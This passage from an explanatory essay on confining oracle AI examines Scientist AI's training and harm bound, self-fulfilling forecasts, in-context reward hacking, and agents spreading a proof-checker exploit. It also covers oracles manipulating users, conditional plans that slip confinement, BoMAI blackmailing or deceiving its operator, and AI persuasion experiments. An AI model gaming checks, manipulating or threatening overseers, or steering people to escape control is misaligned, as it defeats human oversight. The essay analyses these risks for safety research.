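Users get a range instead of a single number even when there is only one self-consistent answer, and so no choice to remove from the oracle. For fairly regular reactions, Heitzig proves that the smallest interval runs from the result without a forecast to the self-consistent answer that repeated forecasts would reach from there. For the company, that range is 6 to 10.5. An oracle that announced 10.5, the only self-consistent number, would have been exactly right. The range is wider because the definition allows for readers who ignore the answer.

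Some discretion also moves to the designers, who have to choose between the smallest set and the even-handed one. This is an improvement because they can choose once, in public, before anyone has asked a question. A harder problem is that the rule requires f, the reaction to every possible announcement, but we can observe only the reaction to the announcement the oracle makes. Heitzig lists this as an open question. An oracle with biased estimates of f would follow the rule and still get the wrong set, so somebody has to ensure that the estimates are unbiased.

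### The Scientist AI predictor

Bengio and colleagues try to ensure this through training. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, combines the predictor with a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that controls which queries the predictor receives and which outputs are released.

Before training, an automated process rewrites the data. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the dataset records that the website made this claim, and whether the claim is true becomes a separate question for the predictor to estimate. The purpose is to make the predictor explain what people write instead of imitating it, since people's writing is full of goals and attempts to persuade. Training then pushes the predictor towards

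Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where Dₙ is the dataset of n records, P₀ is a broad prior over how the world might work, and the result is the probability of statement y given x and the data. The dataset is fixed before training starts, so nothing that happens after deployment can affect this target.

Under consequence-invariant training, developers also cannot choose between saved versions of a predictor by how accurate they were in use, so the hospital could not pick model B for its perfect record. But most organizations would decide which forecasting system to trust by checking forecasts against results, and they would have to stop using those checks to choose between versions.

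The predictor can still estimate what its own announcements would do. The scaffold can ask how likely the startup is to succeed if the system announces 10 per cent, and treats the announcement as an action, not as evidence about the startup. It then looks for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(announce q))

where Q is the predictor's estimate. If several numbers do, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted probability of harm. If none does, it can choose the number that misses by the least. For the hospital that would be 30 per cent, which is 20 percentage points too high. Heitzig offers his own rule as a criterion for this step, although he acknowledges that it produces a set while the scaffold releases a single output.

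Before releasing any answer, the scaffold also has the predictor estimate how much releasing it, rather than saying nothing, would raise the probability of a harm the designers have specified. If the increase is too large, the scaffold withholds the answer. The complete system therefore does take consequences into account, but it does so in code that people can inspect.

Bengio and colleagues use a toy example to show what the training rule is meant to prevent. A number goes up or down by one at each step, and the system announces the probability that it will go up. If the announced probability is between 25 and 75 per cent, it becomes the true probability. A predictor could announce 75 per cent whenever the number is below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it is above. This would hold the number near 10 while keeping the forecasts perfectly calibrated. The predictor would need no memory to do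 this, because each question includes the current number.

A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat mirror-image futures alike. If it gives a 60 per cent chance of going up from 5, it must give a 60 per cent chance of going down from −5. No predictor with this symmetry can push the number towards 10 from every side, but it can still push the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. A real city has far fewer exact mirror images than a number line. The rule also applies to the training process, but a half-trained predictor can still break the symmetry if its errors are lopsided.

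### The bound on dangerous predictors

The safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it, even with the check on each release, would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount. At every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialized predictors are grouped by approximate training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a million is dangerous at every level of loss, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability that a trained predictor is dangerous is at most one in a thousand.

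The proof takes a few lines and only adds up the probabilities over all levels of loss. The theorem is useful only if C and R are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue but don't prove. They expect R to be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the predictor to misjudge 100 replies to each user as safe. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, only a fraction 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of predictors would make them all. Real errors probably wouldn't be independent, but the theorem doesn't require them to be.

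If a single error were enough, the same calculation would give 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore limit the argument to harms that require many errors or very large ones. The argument is much less reassuring about Armstrong and O'Rourke's worst case, in which one message gets the oracle released.

C should be small because training contains no signal about consequences, so training could concentrate on dangerous predictors only by accident. Nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. Researchers could look for dangerous predictors with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

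Bengio and colleagues also state the limits of their result. The theorem does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or agents built around the predictor. It doesn't show that the ideal estimate Pₙ would recognize every hazard, because the data may not contain enough information. The theorem also covers only a single predictor, not several that interact. The safety case further assumes that many individually acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable risk, and that saying nothing is safe. The second assumption would fail for an office that needs to know whether to evacuate before a flood.

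### The next training run

The dataset is fixed only for one training run, and the next run's data may include records of what followed the system's answers.

The company example shows what a successor could learn from this. Suppose the first predictor has no information about readers, the scaffold announces 6, and the company earns 7.8. The second predictor's data include that result, but one result isn't enough to work out how profits respond to forecasts. If the scaffold then announces 7.8 and the company earns 8.88, the third predictor has two pairs of numbers. The forecast rose by 1.8 and the profit by 1.08, so each extra unit of forecast adds 0.6 to the profit. If the relationship is a straight line, the predictor can calculate the self-consistent answer of 10.5 without any more rounds. It can also calculate what to announce to produce any other profit somebody might want, such as 8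 for a profit of 9.

Each run can therefore increase the system's ability to steer, although the training rule still gives it no incentive to steer. The records must include the announcements as well as the results. If the developers recorded only the profits, the predictors could not separate the effect of the forecast from ordinary growth.

People outside the training process could reintroduce the incentive. If a ministry renews contracts with whichever vendor's forecasts came true most often, it selects for self-fulfilling forecasts, even if each vendor trains on fixed data. The rule against using deployment results would have to apply to customers as well as developers, because customers' choices form an outer loop like the ones in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

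A dangerous predictor could also affect its successors without any incentive to do so. Bengio and colleagues note that manipulating future data brings no reward in the current run. But if a predictor distorted events for some other reason, the next run would learn from a world the predictor had already influenced. The safety argument depends on nobody having engineered the data to steer the next predictor towards harm, which becomes harder to guarantee with each generation. The risk also grows with the number of runs. If each of ten runs has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a dangerous predictor, the chance that at least one does is about 1 per cent.

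Earlier answers can also keep evidence out of the data. Fybish and Susnjak describe lending models that learn only from approved loans, since nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If a traffic predictor wrongly predicts that closing the north bridge would cause chaos, the city never closes it, and no later dataset contains the observation that would correct the mistake.

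### Language models that see their own results

Language models can close the feedback loop within a single session. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) uses the term "agentic oracle" for a system that pursues a goal through its own sequence of steps, has access to an environment such as files, databases or the web, or does both. A system with such access can inspect the current state, act, check the result and repeat. This definition extends "oracle" well beyond systems that may only answer questions, but many deployed systems combine goal pursuit with access to an environment.

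Such a system can improve its score in ways its designers did not intend by reacting to feedback in its context, the text it is working from. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. It requires no change to the weights, so fixed training data and consequence-invariant training do not prevent it. If the transport office pastes each day's measured delays into a running session and asks for better recommendations, the system can find by trial and error which ones lower the measured delays, including any that do so without reducing actual delays.

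An exploit can spread when AI systems read one another's outputs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When the problems became too difficult, one agent discovered a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. News of the bug spread quickly, and other agents exploited it on other unsolved problems. Some agents instead pointed out the cheating to the rest, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott.

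This is one case study, and the agents had a shared channel and a score to maximize, which a well-designed oracle would lack. But it illustrates how few conditions a feedback loop requires. One agent's output became another's input, and a trick that one agent had found by chance became common practice. Some agents used the same channel to object. According to Paglieri and colleagues, these agents might have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in the experimenters.

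### An agent with less bandwidth

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, doubt that answering questions makes a system fundamentally different from an agent. They argue that an oracle whose answers have lasting effects on the world is an agent whose actions are text. It has less control than other agents and can do less at a time. Even if its only goal is to minimize future prediction error, it has an incentive to make the future more predictable and to manipulate users into asking easier questions.

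A traffic oracle could also reduce its average error without changing the traffic, by influencing which questions people ask. Suppose its forecasts are off by an average of 5 minutes for Friday evenings and 1 minute for Sunday mornings. If half of the questions concern each, its average error is 3 minutes. If it discouraged questions about Fridays, for example by giving long and unhelpful answers, until they made up only a fifth of the total, its average error would fall to 1.8 minutes. This shift in the questions is an example of auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's inputs caused by its own outputs.

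Most of this is compatible with what Bengio and colleagues argue. The claim that an oracle is an agent with less bandwidth is about its ability to affect people, which the Scientist AI predictor also has through its answers. The scaffold explicitly calculates those effects. The claim about incentives assumes a goal that includes reducing future errors. A predictor trained only to match a fixed dataset gains nothing if next year's questions become easier, because those questions are not in the data.

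It is still disputed whether training on fixed data produces a system that pursues low error only on those data. A predictor that pursued low error in general, including future error, could do equally well in training, and the two would behave differently only once their answers began to change the world. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a predictor would have to distort many safety estimates in a coordinated way to do serious harm, and that predictors like this are rare. This is the assumption that R is small, which they argue for but have not tested by measurement.

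## People who carry information in and out

An oracle with frozen weights, no memory and no sensors can still be part of a feedback loop, because its users can supply whatever the designers removed. For example, on Monday an engineer at a transport office reads the oracle's signal plan and programs it into the traffic lights. During the week she sees queues forming at the north bridge, and the following Monday she asks the oracle how to clear them. She has acted as its actuator by carrying out the plan, as its sensor by noticing the queues, and as its memory by remembering them until she asked about them.

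### How reliably people close the loop

For a person to complete the feedback loop, they have to read the answer, act on it, see the result and let it influence the next question. Only the reading is close to certain. People ignore a lot of advice, and they often can't tell what it did, since all they see after a plan prevents a jam is a quiet week. The next question may also be about something else.

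Suppose the office follows 60 per cent of the oracle's plans, notices the effects of half of those, and mentions what it noticed in 40 per cent of its next questions. The loop then closes in 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12 per cent of weeks, which is too rare to steer anything that changes quickly. If deviations in the city's traffic grow by 40 per cent a week, their squares grow by 96 per cent. As with missed observations in the pinball example, the average squared deviation then grows without limit once 51 per cent or more of the reports go missing, and here 88 per cent do. But if deviations grow by only 2 per cent a week, the oracle could lose up to 96 per cent of its reports and still keep the average squared deviation bounded, provided the remaining reports are accurate.

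Unlike cables, people who carry information have their own goals. The engineer asks about the north bridge because she wants shorter queues there, so the loop she closes adjusts traffic towards her target. It may or may not also serve a target of the oracle's.

### Loops that systems exploit

In the comments on Heninger and Johnson's post about chaos, one reader argued that even an oracle can act, by giving answers that get people to further its intentions. Another replied that such a system is an agent whose outputs happen to be answers, not an oracle. The feedback loop through the engineer exists in either case. The system exploits it only if it chooses answers for their effect on what people do or report back. Such a system would answer differently if it expected the engineer to throw the results away.

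For example, suppose plan A reliably saves each driver 5 minutes a week. Plan B is untested and equally likely to save 8 minutes or nothing, which averages 4. An oracle that values only the current week recommends A. An oracle that adds up the savings over a year recommends trying B on the city for the first week as an experiment, because the engineer's measurements will show it which plan is better. It expects to save each driver 4 minutes in that week and an average of 6.5 in each of the other 51, for a total of 335.5 minutes, compared with 260 from using plan A all year.

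The office might gladly agree to this experiment if it knew about it. But the same calculation could lead the oracle to propose a slightly bad plan that reveals whether anyone checks its work. To test for this, the office could ask two copies of the oracle the same question and tell only one that nobody will report back. Different answers would be evidence of exploitation, but identical answers would prove little because the oracle might not believe what the office told it.

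### Answers that contain their own feedback loop

The hardest case for a one-shot design is an answer that includes rules for responding to later events. The oracle might recommend lengthening the green phase by five seconds whenever the queue at the north bridge passes 20 cars, and shortening it whenever the queue falls below five. The oracle never learns what happened, but the engineer following the rule sees the queue and makes the corrections on its behalf. If she programs the rule into the signal controller, the controller makes the corrections without her.

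A limit on length does little to prevent this. Suppose the office chooses one of four signal plans each week for ten weeks, after a weekly report that traffic is "too high" or "too low". An answer that covers every possible sequence of reports must specify a plan for 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 situations, at 2 bits each. A rule that uses only the latest report needs just two plans, one for each kind of report. That takes 4 bits, fewer than the 5 bits in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example of a safe message. A list of permitted answers gives better protection, but only if people check the rules as well as the plans. Four plans make 16 such rules, and switching back and forth between two harmless plans might cause trouble that neither would cause alone.

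Another reader of Heninger and Johnson's post thought that asking for this kind of answer was the sensible way to use an oracle. People would ask an aligned oracle for plans rather than predictions of unpredictable things, and it would find plans that don't depend on such predictions. Another participant in the discussion considered how an outside intervention could have a lasting effect if people can see and undo it. Unless the intervention disabled those people, it would have to set up something in the world that repairs itself and keeps steering towards the original target. A conditional plan fits that description if its reader is willing to follow it.

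Most conditional advice is still ordinary good advice, such as a doctor telling a patient to come back if the fever lasts more than three days. The queue rule is similar because the engineers chose its target, see the same readings it uses, and can switch it off.

A conditional answer defeats the confinement when it steers events towards an outcome the reader didn't choose or can't recognize. A plan that funnels the city's traffic into one corridor might include instructions on what to tell residents who complain and which street to reopen for a week if a councillor asks questions. The engineers' main advantage over a blind oracle is that they can wait and react, and anyone who follows these instructions gives the plan part of that advantage. Instructions for handling objections therefore deserve more suspicion than those for handling queues, though many legitimate project plans contain both.

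Designs and programs are harder to supervise than written steps, because a person following steps can stop at one that looks wrong, while a program runs it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an oracle could offer people brilliant technology with flaws they cannot detect. If the program is itself a learning system, running it releases a substitute for the confined oracle.

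The lack of feedback still makes the oracle's task harder, because it has to write the program without testing it in the city, and long programs rarely work the first time. Users can easily remove this obstacle by running the program, copying the error messages into the next question and asking for a corrected version. They would do this for good reasons, but it would give the oracle the test results it lacked.

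### The operator in BoMAI's room

BoMAI puts a human operator in a sealed room with the machine and ends each episode before the operator leaves. The operator is there to score tasks that nobody knows how to score automatically, such as constructing a good argument. Cohen and colleagues state that the operator is not a safety measure.

Because the operator gives the reward, BoMAI has an incentive to influence the operator during the episode, though not afterwards. Cohen and colleagues point out that it can affect the outside world only by making the operator its agent, with or without the operator's knowledge.

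"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" treats blackmail as the most serious possibility here. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless it receives a high reward, and it would have no reason to cancel the threat afterwards, since it doesn't care about the outside world. The paper gives two reasons not to consider this extremely dangerous. The operator can make the threat empty by doing nothing after leaving the room, and threatening a catastrophe is probably not BoMAI's most credible option.

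Doing nothing is a good defence for an operator who knows about the threat. It helps less when an operator cooperates unknowingly, for example if the plan in his notebook has a hidden flaw. He went into the room to get a plan that the office intends to use, so doing nothing would defeat the purpose of the visit.

Cohen and colleagues regard ordinary deception as a problem people can fix by trial and error. If a convincing solution turns out to be faulty, people learn from the failure and send a better-informed team to judge BoMAI's next attempt. One episode later, the same team has BoMAI argue as strongly as it can against that attempt. Each round should make the team harder to fool. However, BoMAI also aims to convince the team with its counter-argument, so the team may need a reply to it, and then a reply to that reply.

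Trial and error is safe only if every form of deception does limited damage. Suppose one in 50 of the ways to win over an operator would leave him with beliefs that do serious harm outside. If the tricks are independent, developers who block each one and try again would have a 33 per cent chance of hitting at least one harmful trick in 20 attempts. For example, an operator whom BoMAI has persuaded to be generous might still hold the beliefs that made him generous when he leaves, and pass them on to colleagues. BoMAI's reward doesn't favour spreading those beliefs, so severe harm is less likely than if BoMAI were aiming for it, but it is still possible.

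A second operator, whose only power is to end the episode, could watch the first for signs of undue influence. An operator's good intentions give much less protection. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* notes that an oracle could tempt an altruistic gatekeeper by offering a world without poverty, war or disease.

### What conversation adds to a message

A one-shot design prevents an AI from adapting its case to the reader's replies. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations with single messages in three experiments, which covered 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The discussions averaged seven turns and nine minutes.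 Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation.

Conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinions by 2.94 points more than the message did, a 41 per cent larger effect. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52 per cent. By these figures, the message alone moved people by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10, so taking away the conversation removed only about a third of the effect. A month after the first experiment, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

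The comparison doesn't isolate the value of feedback, because a conversation also contains far more text than 200 words. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the amount of text matters. In four experiments with 18,978 conversations, AI systems competed with human persuaders, who included the winners of a persuasion tournament, debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and professional fundraisers. Most of them could win prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

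| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers measured these shifts against a chat about a non-political topic. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader.

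The researchers then made the AI write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. Its average message fell from 294 words to 55, but conversations still lasted between six and seven turns. The restrictions reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or about 30 per cent, and it now only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI could still read and respond to every reply, so its lead didn't come from feedback alone. Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and their number closely predicted persuasiveness across both humans and AI systems. The researchers changed speed and length together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

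These results favour confinement designs that combine a one-shot limit with a length limit. A single answer of 2,000 words could contain as much text as one of the unrestricted conversations. To measure what feedback adds by itself, researchers would have to compare a conversation with a single message of the same total length.

Memory wipes stop an AI from tailoring its arguments to someone it has talked to before, so their value depends partly on how much personalization adds to persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the research as conflicting, because Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. If the smaller estimate is right, wiping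 what an AI knows about its user makes it only slightly less persuasive.

People also acted on what the AI told them, at least when the stakes were low. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI raised the average donation by 21p compared with the non-political chat, while fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for seven years raised it by 7p. Neither effect was detectable when the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later. The effects on political opinion also faded. Among people who answered again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

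The participants in these studies were volunteers in online surveys who weren't guarding anything, and nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A trained operator who expects manipulation may be harder to persuade, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive. The studies show that current systems can shift opinions in a few minutes of text, but not that a system could persuade an operator to let it out of a box.

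### From one session to the next

Users can also connect AI sessions that the designers kept separate by copying an answer from one chat window into another and asking for an opinion on it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies of people who summon chatbots into public political debates online. The chatbot receives text from the debate, and its reply becomes part of the debate, where another user can include it in the next request. Wiping the chatbot's memory doesn't remove that reply. In their own experiments, the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep human persuaders from using AI-generated text, but this precaution doesn't show how common such copying is.

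People can carry an AI's way of arguing as well as its text. The coached debaters in the 2026 study spent eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards their messages were 19 per cent longer and they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could have been chance. The debaters were deliberately trying to learn from the AI, but the result shows that people can pick up its habits.

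If developers collect the reactions of many users, they can train the AI on them. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted how much each reply would change a person's opinion. A chatbot then generated at least 12 possible replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open-source chatbots 2.3 points more persuasive on average, and a small one that could run on a laptop rivaled GPT-4o. Training chatbots only to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

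Participants' ratings supplied the feedback in these conversations and the researchers closed the loop, so no chatbot had to remember a user or observe what happened next. The UK AI Security Institute does not allow researchers to share most transcripts from the 2026 study, because transcripts with a record of how much each person's views changed could likewise be used to train persuasive models.

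### Rules for the people who use an oracle

An office that can't remove its staff from the loop can still restrict what they carry. Writing every question in advance prevents earlier answers from influencing later questions, although it makes step-by-step checking difficult and requires more questions. Suppose the office wants to know which of six causes led to a traffic jam and has eight follow-up questions about each cause. It needs nine questions if it can choose the follow-ups after the first answer, but 49 if it has to write them all beforehand. The oracle would then produce more than five times as many answers, which defeats much of the purpose of limiting its output. Questions written in advance also leak results if the office attaches the latest traffic figures to them.

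Using a different person for each question prevents the oracle from influencing any one person over many conversations. This could help if persuasion builds up with repeated contact, which the persuasion experiments didn't establish. But it also exposes more people to the oracle. Suppose a certain kind of message would persuade one reader in 50. If one person reads the answers to 50 questions, there is a 2 per cent chance that this person is susceptible. If 50 different people read them, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one is.

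The office can reduce this risk by requiring two new readers to approve each answer. If their susceptibility is independent, the chance that both will be persuaded is one in 2,500 per question, or about 2 per cent over 50 questions. That estimate is optimistic, because an argument that works on one person often works on others. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI significantly outperformed human persuaders in 45 of 49 participant groups. The readers would also have to avoid sharing their experiences, because briefing one another or reading the same case file would restore the memory that the rotation was meant to remove.

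Checking before acting interrupts the loop at a more useful point, between the answer and its effect. Preferably, the people who check should not be those who read the oracle's arguments. Engineers could test a traffic signal plan in a simulator without seeing any explanation, so that persuasive text couldn't influence their verdict. But an explanation often makes a plan easier to check, especially if it identifies the assumptions that matter. The simulator's designers may also have left out something relevant, such as how residents will react.

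The strictest rule is to refuse any answer that nobody can evaluate. Evaluating an answer has to mean testing it, because people's impressions are a poor guide. In the 2026 conversations, the share of false claims had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. An operator's feeling of being well informed after talking to an oracle is therefore little evidence that it told the truth.

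This rule would prevent the office from acting on a program too long to inspect or a plan whose benefits nobody can explain. It would also exclude correct discoveries that nobody can understand, which are among the main reasons to build an oracle more capable than people.

### People consult an oracle in order to be moved

All these rules face the objection that people ask an oracle for advice so that the advice can change what they do. If the office would have chosen plan A anyway, an answer that recommends A adds only reassurance. The oracle is most useful when it moves the office from A to something better, so a rule that makes staff harder to influence also makes good advice less likely to help.

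The size of this loss depends on whether the rule can distinguish good advice from bad. Suppose that 90 of an oracle's next 100 answers would help and 10 would do harm. If the office ignored half the answers at random, it would follow, on average, 45 helpful ones and 5 harmful ones. If it used a test that passed 80 per cent of helpful answers and 10 per cent of harmful ones, it would follow 72 helpful answers and 1 harmful one. The office would lose two helpful answers for each harmful one it avoided with the test, compared with nine under random refusal.

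Fixed questions and rotating readers are closer to random refusal, because they restrict communication regardless of the oracle's answer. They make the most sense for answers that the office can't test well. If engineers can try a signal plan on one junction and reverse it the same afternoon, checking does more good and has fewer drawbacks, even though somebody may mention the trial's result in the next question.
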